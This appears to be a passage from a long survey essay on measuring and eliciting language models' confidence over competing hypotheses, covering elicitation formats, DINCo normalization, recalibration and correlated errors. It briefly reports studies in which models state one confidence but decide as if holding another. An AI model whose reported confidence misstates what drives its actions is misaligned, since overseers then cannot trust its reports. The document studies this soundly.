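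There is fairly good evidence that capable models act on their own confidence, at least in simple decisions. In the experiment described earlier, raising Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence signal from the lowest setting to the highest reduced the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of this effect came from confidence shifting towards the available answers, and about a quarter from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. In a separate test that did not alter the model, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

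Smolin and Wilder found that asking a model for a single probability could replace most of their longer questioning. For the best models, that probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other responses. One of their tasks resembles the engineer's problem because the model had to choose which of two experimental conditions to prioritise in a follow-up study.

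A stated probability might still leave out something that influences the model's decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking for a probability and a decision in separate conversations. They then checked whether the decision helped to predict the truth once the probability was known. If the probability reflects all the information the model uses, the decision should not help. Suppose the model gives the single-cause explanation 30% in many outages, but asks for a disk test more often in those where the disk has failed. Its decisions then contain information that its stated confidence lacks. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in four medical settings, though the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

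*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports less favourable results. Models gained one point for a correct answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so the best policy was to answer only when confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%. The models almost never declined, even at penalties of up to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.54 at penalties of 10 and above. It rose to −0.09 when the researchers applied the best policy to the model's stated confidences instead of letting it decide whether to answer.

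These results show that the models failed to adjust how much confidence they required before answering, not that they ignored their ranking of the answers. The server model could likewise follow its ranking by investigating the two-fault explanation first, then apply a risky fix with far too little confidence. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest model they examined for this came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, so the failure may be shrinking. The empirical premise is better supported for the order in which a model investigates hypotheses than for whether it acts.

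### What an honest report has to match

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) distinguish a report that matches the world from one that matches the model's internal state. They call the second "faithful uncertainty", which is the property that faithful calibration measures. On their account, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. A model can be faithful and still wrong, and they call such an error an honest mistake.

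If the outage tool displays the mapped score, "single cause, 70%", as the model's opinion, it misreports that opinion even if 70% is the better estimate. The tool could show the score honestly by labelling it as the success rate of similar explanations.

Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is also easier to achieve than accuracy, because a model needs only information about itself. But this assumes that the model has a single internal state to match. If a model states 30% for a cause but names that cause in nine out of ten sampled answers, a report of its confidence can't match both measurements.

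### Users need reliable numbers, whatever their origin

An engineer repairing a website wants to know which explanation is probably true. If a rubric and a table of past outcomes give better probabilities than the model does, the engineer should use them. The source of a forecast changes neither its score under a scoring rule nor the cost of replacing the wrong disk. *PACE-LM* (2023) used GPT-4 to estimate a confidence for each root cause that an automated system had predicted for a cloud outage, so that on-call engineers could make better decisions. It also noted that the systems predicting root causes may vary across time and services, which is a good reason to want a confidence estimate that doesn't depend on the internals of one of them.

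This objection succeeds when a person makes the decision. The thesis can't be that a mapped score is useless, or that a worse number is better because the model produced it. But the engineer has reason to look at the model's confidence too. In the version of the example where 6 of the 20 explanations were true, an engineer who used only the 70% would estimate the chance that the disk is to blame at more than twice its real value.

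The objection is weaker when the model has permission to restart machines or change settings, because its own ranking of the hypotheses then determines what happens, not the confidence shown to the engineer. Even if a dashboard shows a perfectly calibrated 70%, the model could still renew a certificate that wasn't causing the problem.

### Recalibration is cheap

If the model's confidences are wrong, perhaps someone can simply correct them afterwards. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was only 0.046 after temperature scaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 50 labelled examples from a new setting can recover most of the calibration a model loses when it moves there.

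Sometimes the correction needs only one new number. Suppose half of all proposed explanations used to be true, but after a change of equipment only 35% are. If true explanations still get the same spread of scores as before, and so do false ones, the new odds are

old odds × (0.35/0.65) / (0.5/0.5).

The old value of 70% corresponds to odds of 2.33, so the new odds are 1.26, or a probability of 56%, which an engineer could work out on paper.

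The calculation fails if the equipment change also affects which explanations get high scores, and in practice a fitted correction often transfers badly. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested confidence thresholds that determine when a model answers. A Llama model answered 69.5% of questions from one multiple-choice collection when the threshold came from that collection, but 28.8% when it came from another. When the researchers transferred a threshold between two collections of open-ended factual questions, the model answered none, no matter how many examples from the new collection they added.

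Small differences between methods can also matter. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that reduced calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language of the questions changed. A variant that did well on familiar data did worse than the model's raw token probabilities when moved between two sets of mathematics problems. So recalibration is easy only with recent outcomes from the right setting, and a company may need years to collect 50 diagnosed outages on a new system.

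Even a successful correction can't improve discrimination if it preserves the order of the scores. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding uncertain answers, it also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

Recalibration fully answers the argument in one arrangement, where a surrounding program corrects the model's confidences and then uses the corrected values to choose the next step. Those values become the ranking of the whole system, so testing them tests the system's own ranking, as the thesis recommends.

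### Independent checks and shared errors

A model that overlooked evidence while diagnosing the outage may overlook it again when it rates its diagnosis. On this view, its 0.7 mostly repeats the original judgment and should count for little compared with an outside check. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, supports this worry. The researchers gave models answers known to be wrong and recorded which ones they accepted. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how persuasive each source's errors were.

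Models also seem to have little private information about when they are right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Neither had an advantage on its own answers. When the answers were visible, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity contains information about its own correctness that another model's activity lacks. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activity or that of another model reading the same question. On complete test sets, the other model's activity generally worked about as well. However, the models were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of factual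 questions, so one model's activity could predict another's correctness. On questions where only one of the two models was right, using a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Diagnosing an outage involves both recall and reasoning, so these results (mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters) suggest that self-assessment would have at most a small advantage in that task.

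How much an outside check adds depends on how independent it is. Suppose the model gives the two-fault explanation a 70% probability, and a second model accepts 80% of true explanations and 20% of false ones. If the two models' errors are independent, acceptance multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability to 90%. If the second model tends to make the same mistakes and accepts 60% of the first model's false explanations, acceptance raises the probability only to 76%.

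A second model often makes the same mistakes as the first. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors. Checking against the world avoids much of this problem. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that AI research systems should make only the claims that independent, world-grounded evaluation supports, and that a successful test doesn't automatically justify the strongest reading of it. If replacing the disk brings the website back, the engineer may conclude that the replacement restored service, but not yet that the disk was the only fault.

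The objection is right that evidence that can be checked directly should outweigh the model's stated confidence. An expired certificate, for example, can be confirmed by reading its date. But a model that repeats its own errors when it assesses itself will be too confident, and only a test of its confidence will show by how much. The objection is therefore a reason to test the model's ranking before relying on it.

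### Explanatory virtues as guides to truth

One objection is that the rubric may deserve more weight because simple explanations are more often true. But simplicity is a good guide here only if counting faults is a good way to estimate their joint probability. Suppose a disk failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance on a given day, and the network and certificate faults each have a 1 in 100 chance. If those two faults are independent, both occur on 1 day in 10,000, so the single-cause explanation starts out ten times as probable. But if one faulty software update can cause both, and the second fault follows the first half the time, they occur together on 1 day in 200, and the two-fault explanation is five times as probable as the disk failure.

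Philosophers disagree about whether explanatory virtues add anything to ordinary probability. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Explanation isn't a term in the theorem, but Lipton argued that explanatory considerations should help to set the priors and, where necessary, the likelihoods.

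Suppose the model in the server example initially gave the single-cause explanation 75%, because it was simpler, and the two-fault explanation 25%. The error logs had a probability of 10% under the single-cause explanation and 70% under the two-fault one. Multiplying gives 0.075 and 0.175, which rescale to the model's final confidences of 30% and 70%. The 30% already takes simplicity into account, so an engineer who raised it because the explanation is simple would count simplicity twice.

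The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg suggested a different role for explanation, in which explanatory considerations could favour some ways of dividing up the possibilities over others. Some Bayesians hold that a reasoner with no relevant information should give every possibility the same prior, but the result depends on how the reasoner divides them up. If one or two of a server's four components have failed, an even split between "one fault" and "two faults" gives each 50%. But there are four ways for one component to fail and six ways for two to fail, so an even split over these ten possibilities gives 40% and 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that how explanatory considerations would favour one division over another remains unclear.

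The philosopher Igor Douven goes further than Lipton and Weisberg. In his view, as summarised in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025), the best explanation gets a bonus beyond its prior and likelihood. Adding a bonus of 0.05 to the single cause's product of prior and likelihood would raise that figure from 0.075 to 0.125, and the cause's probability from 30% to 42%.

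Van Fraassen raised two objections to giving explanation such a role. One is that a better explanation must be more informative, and a more informative theory can't be more likely to be true. This is clearly correct when one theory extends another, since "the disk failed because it overheated" can't be more probable than "the disk failed". But it isn't obvious for rivals such as the disk failure and the two-fault explanation, neither of which contains the other.

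He also objects that anyone who departs from Bayes' rule can be led to accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Defenders of the bonus reply that the benefits of departing from the rule may outweigh this risk. In simulations by Douven and others, rules with a bonus sometimes gave the true hypothesis a high probability sooner than Bayes' rule did.

Research on people gives mixed results about whether explanatory considerations improve accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Douven in which participants who gave more weight to these considerations were more accurate under a standard scoring rule. It also describes work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo showing that people in some situations greatly overestimate the probability of simpler explanations. These findings can both be true because the right weight for simplicity depends on the subject and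 on how often faults in that subject have a common cause.

So explanatory virtues may well be evidence of truth, and a rubric that measures them may sometimes outperform a model's own confidence. But someone still has to compare scores with outcomes to find out how much each virtue should count. The debate is also no reason to ignore the model's ranking. If virtues are guides to truth, a good reasoner's credences should already reflect them, and a calibration test will show whether they do.

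### Models without a stable ranking

The argument assumes that the model has a ranking to test. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models generate candidate explanations but don't genuinely evaluate them against reality. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, make a related point about stated confidence. They hold that a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often it is right, so calibration has to come from outside. (All three are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, a company that has built a system of the kind they recommend instead.)

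The numbers do vary. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and give probabilities each time. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning the model happened to produce. They also found that weaker models required more confidence for the same choice when the prompt described it as a bet. On the server problem, five runs of one model might give the single cause 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the engineer who sees only one of them won't know about the others.

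Part of this instability is harmless. If one run takes account of an unusual line in the error log and another doesn't, their confidences should differ. The runs also have something in common, since Smolin and Wilder could still predict a run's decisions to some extent from a different run on the same case. Where the differences are only noise, averaging helps. The five runs' average confidence is 30%, and its Brier penalty is 0.02 lower than the average of their separate penalties, whichever explanation is true. But the average has the same drawback as a mapped rubric score, because the run that is repairing the server might act on its own 50%.

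An evaluator therefore has to specify whether the ranking under test belongs to a single run or to the model across many runs. A calibration test only compares the model's numbers with outcomes, so evaluators can run it without settling the harder question of whether any such ranking counts as a credence. The objection is decisive only in the extreme case where rewording or repeating a question reorders the hypotheses at random. The model then has no ranking to calibrate, and users should be told this before they see any percentage.

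### What survives of the thesis

Anyone who claims that a system is calibrated, or lets it act on its own ranking of hypotheses, needs to test that ranking. This argument is strongest for capable models that choose their own next steps, and weakest for models inside a program that makes every choice for them. It doesn't show that only the system's own ranking is worth calibrating, because people who make their own decisions should use the most accurate probabilities available, and those will sometimes come from outside checks.

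The engineer can use the mapped 70% to decide whether to order a disk, and the model's 30% to predict what the model will investigate and decide whether to supervise it. Two numbers from the same model can also have different uses. In Kumaran's experiment, stated confidence was a better guide to the model's later decision than to the truth. Token probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number.

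Ideally, the engineer would combine the scores by looking up past explanations that had both a rubric score of 0.9 and a model confidence of 30%. The example has only 20 of these. If 6 were true, the 95% interval for the real frequency would run from about 15% to 52%, which is too wide to be much use. With so few cases, the disagreement between 70% and 30% is mainly a reason to find a quick test that distinguishes the explanations, such as checking the certificate's expiry date, which takes less than a minute.

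## Asking a model for explicit confidences over several hypotheses

Asking a model is the most direct way to learn how it ranks competing hypotheses, but its answer depends heavily on the form of the question. Suppose the hypotheses are two birth years for the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan, 1980 and 1990. An evaluator could name one year and ask for a numerical confidence, ask whether that year is correct, ask for several years with a probability for each, or ask for probabilities that sum to 1. The choice can make the same model look well or badly calibrated.

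### One number for one answer

In the simplest format, the model is given a question and one candidate answer and replies with a single number. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, used the prompt "State your confidence that the candidate answer is correct" and allowed only an integer and a percent sign in reply. Some evaluators use words instead of numbers. Kumaran and colleagues gave each model its own earlier answer and a choice of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

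The usual failure is overconfidence. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked GPT-4.1 to answer questions from MedXpertQA, a difficult medical examination, and state its confidence. The model answered 42% of the questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56, close to the 0.58 it would have had by stating 100% every time. Its confidence also did little to help identify the wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.55.

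Small models can be worse. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that six of seven models stated a confidence of 95% or more in over 87% of the trials with a readable reply. Replacing the number with ten verbal categories did not help, and it disrupted the models' answers to the questions themselves. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that a single stated probability summarized a weak model's beliefs much less well than a strong model's.

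### Rounding and saturation

Stated confidences also cluster at a few high, round values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were correct.

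When a model rates several hypotheses, this clustering produces ties. If it gives 95% to each of two rival diagnoses, you can't tell from its numbers which it considers more likely. Clustering also makes ECE unreliable, because most bins are empty or nearly empty and a small change in their boundaries can move a large share of the replies into different bins.

A model that uses more distinct confidence values does not necessarily distinguish its correct judgments from its incorrect ones better. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had three small models judge whether students' explanations of mathematics problems met a criterion, for 2,100 judgments in all. After each judgment, the model stated the probability that the judgment was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 13 distinct values and had an AUROC of 0.857, GPT-5.4-nano used 36 and had an AUROC of 0.757,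 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used three and had an AUROC of 0.678.

Dai and Wang tested whether changing the confidence scale improved their main measure, metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with how well the model does the task. A value of 1 means that the confidence loses none of the available information. Efficiency was modestly higher for every model on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, rising from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. A scale from 60 to 100 reduced GPT-5.2's efficiency to 0.69, because the models' ratings stayed clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

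Unusual ranges did not stop the models from rounding either. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of the replies, though they are only 7 of the 36 whole numbers in that range. Qwen3-30B also gave replies clearly outside the permitted range 21% of the time.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that smaller response scales increased models' errors on problems where Bayes' theorem fixes the correct probability. A scale from 0 to 20 moves in steps of five percentage points, so it cannot distinguish a 1% chance of a dangerous disease from a 2% chance. Such a scale seems better suited to sorting reliable answers from doubtful ones than to weighing unlikely hypotheses.

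### Asking whether an answer is true

An evaluator can avoid written numbers altogether with a method called P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues described in 2022. The model sees a question and a candidate answer and must reply "Yes" or "No". The evaluator then computes

confidence = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

from the probabilities the model gave to the two words. If "Yes" had a probability of 54% and "No" had 36%, the confidence is 0.54/0.90, or 60%. P(True) falls between an explicit confidence and an implicit ranking, since the evaluator asks about truth directly but reads the number from token probabilities.

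P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, which removes the preference for round numbers, but scores still crowd near 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin applied it to Qwen3-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. So many answers had a confidence close to 1 that any cutoff accepting a reasonable share of the correct answers also accepted about 24% of the wrong ones.

Whether P(True) is better calibrated than a stated number depends on the model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, Wang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.092 for Mistral 3.2 24B with P(True) and 0.242 with a stated number. For Qwen3-4B, the stated number was better, at 0.243 against 0.323. Many users cannot use P(True) because it requires access to token probabilities. Burleigh notes that Anthropic's API does not provide them and that OpenAI disables them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4.

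### Several candidates with a probability each

In top-*k* elicitation, the model lists its *k* best guesses and gives each a probability, so a reader can compare the hypotheses side by side. The method draws on psychological research in which people became less overconfident after considering alternatives.

This format doesn't force the probabilities to be consistent. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns its two guesses probabilities that add up to 110%, although at most one can be right. Asking for more guesses also doesn't always improve calibration. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, asking GPT-4.1 for two guesses instead of one reduced its ECE on multiple-choice questions from 0.263 to 0.178. But when Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked Qwen3-8B for ten guesses on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.341, slightly worse than the 0.310 from rating a single answer.

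Asking a model to rate more options does not seem to improve its calibration much. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to rate two, four or all of the options on MMLU-Pro, its ECE was 0.230, 0.233 and 0.216. Its accuracy fell from 71.6% with two options to 69.5% with all of them.

In a preregistered experiment, Jhang had the model give several estimates for one hypothesis rather than list several hypotheses. The model gave five estimates of the probability that a statement was true, and a weight for each estimate. One statement was that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave this a probability of 2% when asked directly, and the weighted average of its five estimates was 1.925%.

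On problems with known answers, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for estimates alone. Weighting those same five estimates, instead of taking their plain average, changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The added error therefore came from the request for weights, which changed the estimates. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares the same two formats when models receive new information, and finds that the format also affects how far they update.

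### A full distribution that sums to one

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model produce a complete probability distribution. For open questions, their prompt allows fewer than five answers, always includes "None of the above", and requires the confidences to sum to 1. The model reasons about each answer before giving its numbers, and the evaluator treats the most probable answer as the model's choice.

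They compared this format with a single number and with two guesses. The closed questions came from MedQA, MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA, which are all multiple-choice. The open questions came from HotpotQA, where a model must combine several facts, and MedCaseReasoning, a set of clinical diagnosis cases. The table gives the ECE of the chosen answer, averaged over the datasets in each group.

| Model | Questions | One number | Two guesses | Full distribution |
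|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Closed | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B | Open | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-30B | Closed | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-30B | Open | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 | Open | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Closed | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |

The full distribution had the lowest error in every row, and its accuracy was within about two percentage points of the single-number format's. Discrimination also improved, with GPT-4.1's AUROC on closed questions rising from 0.648 with a single number to 0.760 with the full distribution.

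Part of the gain comes simply from scaling the confidences to sum to 1. Without the requirement that they do so, GPT-4.1's ECE on closed questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. Dividing the unconstrained confidences by their total lowered it to 0.109, below the ECE when the model made them sum to 1 itself. On open questions, however, the same division gave GPT-4.1 an AUROC of 0.674, compared with 0.718 when the model did the scaling. Having the model weigh the answers against each other may therefore improve their ranking as well as their scale. Removing the "None of the above" option raised Qwen3-4B's ECE on open questions from 0.331 to 0.501.

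Asking for a full distribution gave worse results on mathematics. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0% and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.239 to 0.305 when it gave a full distribution instead of a single confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step calculation usually leads to one result and leaves few plausible alternatives to list. Training with a reward for calibrated confidence largely removed the disadvantage.

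Strong models were also less well calibrated on MedQA, the easier of the two medical examinations, when they gave a distribution instead of a single confidence. DeepSeek-V3's ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.096, and GPT-4.1's from 0.053 to 0.073. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.06 of its 0.073 ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. A model that answers nearly every question correctly apparently becomes less well calibrated when it has to divide probability among competing answers.

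These figures describe only the top answer, but a user choosing between hypotheses also needs the other probabilities to be right. Wang and colleagues scored Qwen3-4B's whole distributions with a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all the options and runs from 0 (best) to 2. The model scored 0.387 on MedQA but 1.190 on the harder MedXpertQA. Splitting the probability evenly over *n* options scores 1 − 1/*n*, which is always below 1, so an even split would have been more accurate than the model's distribution on MedXpertQA.

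### DINCo and the two birth years

A model can adjust its probabilities to sum to 1 even when it has no information about which hypothesis is true, and the total then hides that lack of information. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore have the model rate each hypothesis independently. In their method, distractor-normalized coherence (DINCo), the model generates rival answers, called distractors, and a total confidence above 1 is treated as a sign that the model has little information about the question.

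Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980" and, in a separate conversation, 0.6 to "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1990". He can't have been born in both years, so the two confidences should total at most 1, but they total 1.2. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes the standard argument against such numbers. Someone who accepts them as fair prices would pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if he was born in 1980, and the same for a ticket on 1990. Together the tickets cost 1.20 and return at most 1. DINCo divides each confidence by the total, so each year gets 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

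The argument for dividing rests on the hypothesis that models are suggestible. On this view, a model that knows little about Kang treats the mention of 1980 as some evidence for 1980, and would do the same for 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that this inflates every rival by roughly the same factor β:

stated confidence = β × underlying confidence.

If the competing hypotheses cover every possibility and the underlying confidences sum to 1, the stated confidences sum to β. Dividing each stated confidence by that total then recovers the underlying value.

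The divisor is never less than 1. If the model rated the two years at 0.3 and 0.2, dividing by their sum, 0.5, would raise them to 0.6 and 0.4, as though no other year were possible. With the minimum, they stay at 0.3 and 0.2, which leaves half the probability for years not on the list.

In a test of the suggestibility hypothesis, Qwen3-8B rated ten answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. A model that recognized when it did not know the right answer would rate all ten low. Qwen3-8B's ratings did add up to nearly 0 on many of the questions it got wrong. But on others the total was so high that both the mean and the median were higher for questions it got wrong than for those it got right. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions meant to challenge leading models.

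This supports the idea that unfamiliar questions inflate confidence, but not necessarily the assumption that every rating is inflated by the same factor. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Tom Griffiths have explained similar excesses by supposing that a model mixes the same prior into every judgment. Part of the excess would then be a fixed amount added to each rating, and division would correct it only roughly.

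Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered two; the correct answer is three. When it rated ten different answers independently, it gave eight of them 100% and the other two 80%, for a total of 960%. DINCo's normalization reduced its confidence in "two" from 100% to 10%. Normalization could not make "three" rank higher, because it divides the confidences of mutually exclusive answers by the same number, which preserves their order. But the lower confidence lets a user distinguish this question from one on which the model accepts only a single answer.

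### Overlapping claims and sampled answers

The total is meaningful only if the rivals exclude each other. Suppose the list of alternatives to 1980 contains both "1990" and "nineteen ninety", each rated 0.6. A plain sum would be 1.8, and the confidence in 1980 would fall to 0.33 merely because one rival appears twice. DINCo corrects for this with a small separate model that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. The normalized confidence in the main claim *c*₀ is

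*f*(*c*₀) / max(1, *f*(*c*₀) + Σ *f*(*c*) · *u*(*c*) · *k*(*c*)),

where *f* is the model's stated confidence and the sum runs over the distractors. The uniqueness weight *u* is 1 divided by the number of distractors that imply *c*, counting *c* itself and using probabilities instead of a yes-or-no count. The contradiction weight *k* is the estimated probability that *c* and *c*₀ contradict each other, averaged over the two orders in which the small model can read them. The two wordings of 1990 each get a uniqueness weight of one half, so the total returns to 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2. A distractor that merely restated 1980 would have a contradiction weight near 0 and drop out.

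Without these corrections, the ECE of the normalized confidence for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA rose from 0.171 to 0.358. Even with them, normalization can lower the confidence in a good answer. Asked what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* keeps in a cello case, Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" (the reference answer is "A machine gun"). It also assigned near-certain confidence to a bomb, a stash of drugs and a jar of pickles, so normalization reduced its confidence in the gun from 100% to 17%.

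In DINCo's last step, the model answers the question several more times, and the evaluator calculates the share of answers that match the main one. The final confidence is the average of this share and the normalized confidence. If four of six answers, counting the original, were 1980, the share would be 67%, and the final confidence would be (0.67 + 0.50)/2, or 58%.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine the two because a model often generates one answer but rates another more highly. They took ten answers to each of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions and compared the one Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate with the one it rated highest under P(True). These were the same answer for only 592 questions, which is direct evidence that a model's explicit confidence and its implicit ranking can put different hypotheses first. The gap may be a different size in other models, since Qwen3-8B is fairly small.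 Some of it could also be noise, because when a model rates several answers close to 100%, tiny differences decide which one comes first.

### How much DINCo improves calibration

Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCo with other methods that need no extra training or labelled examples. DINCo's ECE was lower than that of the best of these methods by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA (four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters), 0.092 on SimpleQA (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.055 on individual claims in generated biographies (Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B). The table compares the methods for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

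| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Ten guesses with a probability each | 0.338 | 0.632 |
| Probability of generating the answer | 0.263 | 0.800 |
| Share of matching samples | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCo | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DINCo without token probabilities | 0.161 | 0.605 |

DINCo was better calibrated here, but the probability of generating the answer separated right from wrong answers slightly better, as measured by AUROC. The version in the last row uses written percentages, which makes it the most relevant for users who see only a model's text. It still had a lower ECE than the older methods, but it separated right from wrong answers less well than counting matching samples.

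DINCo did not improve calibration in every case. For Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.177, worse than the 0.104 for the probability of generating the answer. DINCo also uses about 32% more computation than taking ten samples from Qwen3-8B, but even 100 samples from that model did not match DINCo's calibration.

### What to fix before asking

An evaluator who tries several formats and reports the best one will make a model look better calibrated than it is. Jhang reduced this risk by publishing the hypotheses, the smallest effects of interest and the rules for missing data before the main experiment. A protocol for eliciting confidences should settle at least four other matters in advance.

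**Wording.** The exact text of the prompt should include the scale, the meaning of its endpoints and the reply format. Dai and Wang found that telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference, but in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a paraphrased prompt left Mistral-7B-Instruct with a readable confidence on only 0.2% of the items in one dataset. The protocol should therefore also specify how to handle unreadable replies. Jhang allowed one retry and kept the first valid attempt.

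A model that states its confidence before answering is predicting whether it will succeed, whereas a model that answers first is assessing a particular answer. Burleigh numbered the fields of the reply so that each model had to give its judgment and justification before its confidence. When a question lists several hypotheses, their order must also be chosen. Jhang randomized the order for each item and then kept it fixed.

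**Separate or joint questions.** Filbry and colleagues treat asking in separate chats and asking in a single chat as different tests. Separate chats show whether a model's answers across conversations could all come from one probability distribution, while a single chat tests only whether the model stays consistent within one context. Separate questions are suited to detecting incoherence, as in DINCo. An evaluator who mainly wants usable numbers may prefer a joint question. When Jhang asked for the probabilities of three exhaustive options together and then divided each by their total, the error fell somewhat, but without a confirmed gain in accuracy. Averaging repeated replies is another option, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that it modestly improves coherence.

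Kumaran and colleagues forbade models to reason before stating their confidence, while Wang and colleagues asked them to. Reasoning first can make calibration better or worse. With the full-distribution format, a version of Qwen3-4B trained for long reasoning had a lower ECE than the ordinary version on HotpotQA (0.169 against 0.322) but a higher one on MedXpertQA (0.584 against 0.472).

For the two birth years, an evaluator could decide in advance to ask the model to rate each year in a fresh conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100, with no reasoning before the number. The evaluator would also decide in advance whether to divide the ratings by their total when it exceeds 100%. Otherwise, after seeing two replies of 60%, the evaluator could report either 60% or 50%, whichever looked better.

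## Recovering an implicit ranking from samples, choices and internal states

An evaluator can find out how a model ranks hypotheses without asking it for a number. Suppose a beekeeper finds a colony dead in spring, and the likely causes are mites, starvation and pesticides. The evaluator could ask the model for the cause many times and count the answers, compare the probabilities it gives to the three causes as text, examine its internal activity, or have it choose between causes. Each method produces an implicit ranking, but converting that ranking into probabilities that each cause is true requires a further assumption, which differs from method to method.

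### Counting sampled answers

The evaluator first groups the sampled answers by meaning. If 30 of 50 answers name mites as the cause, 15 name starvation and 5 name pesticides, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

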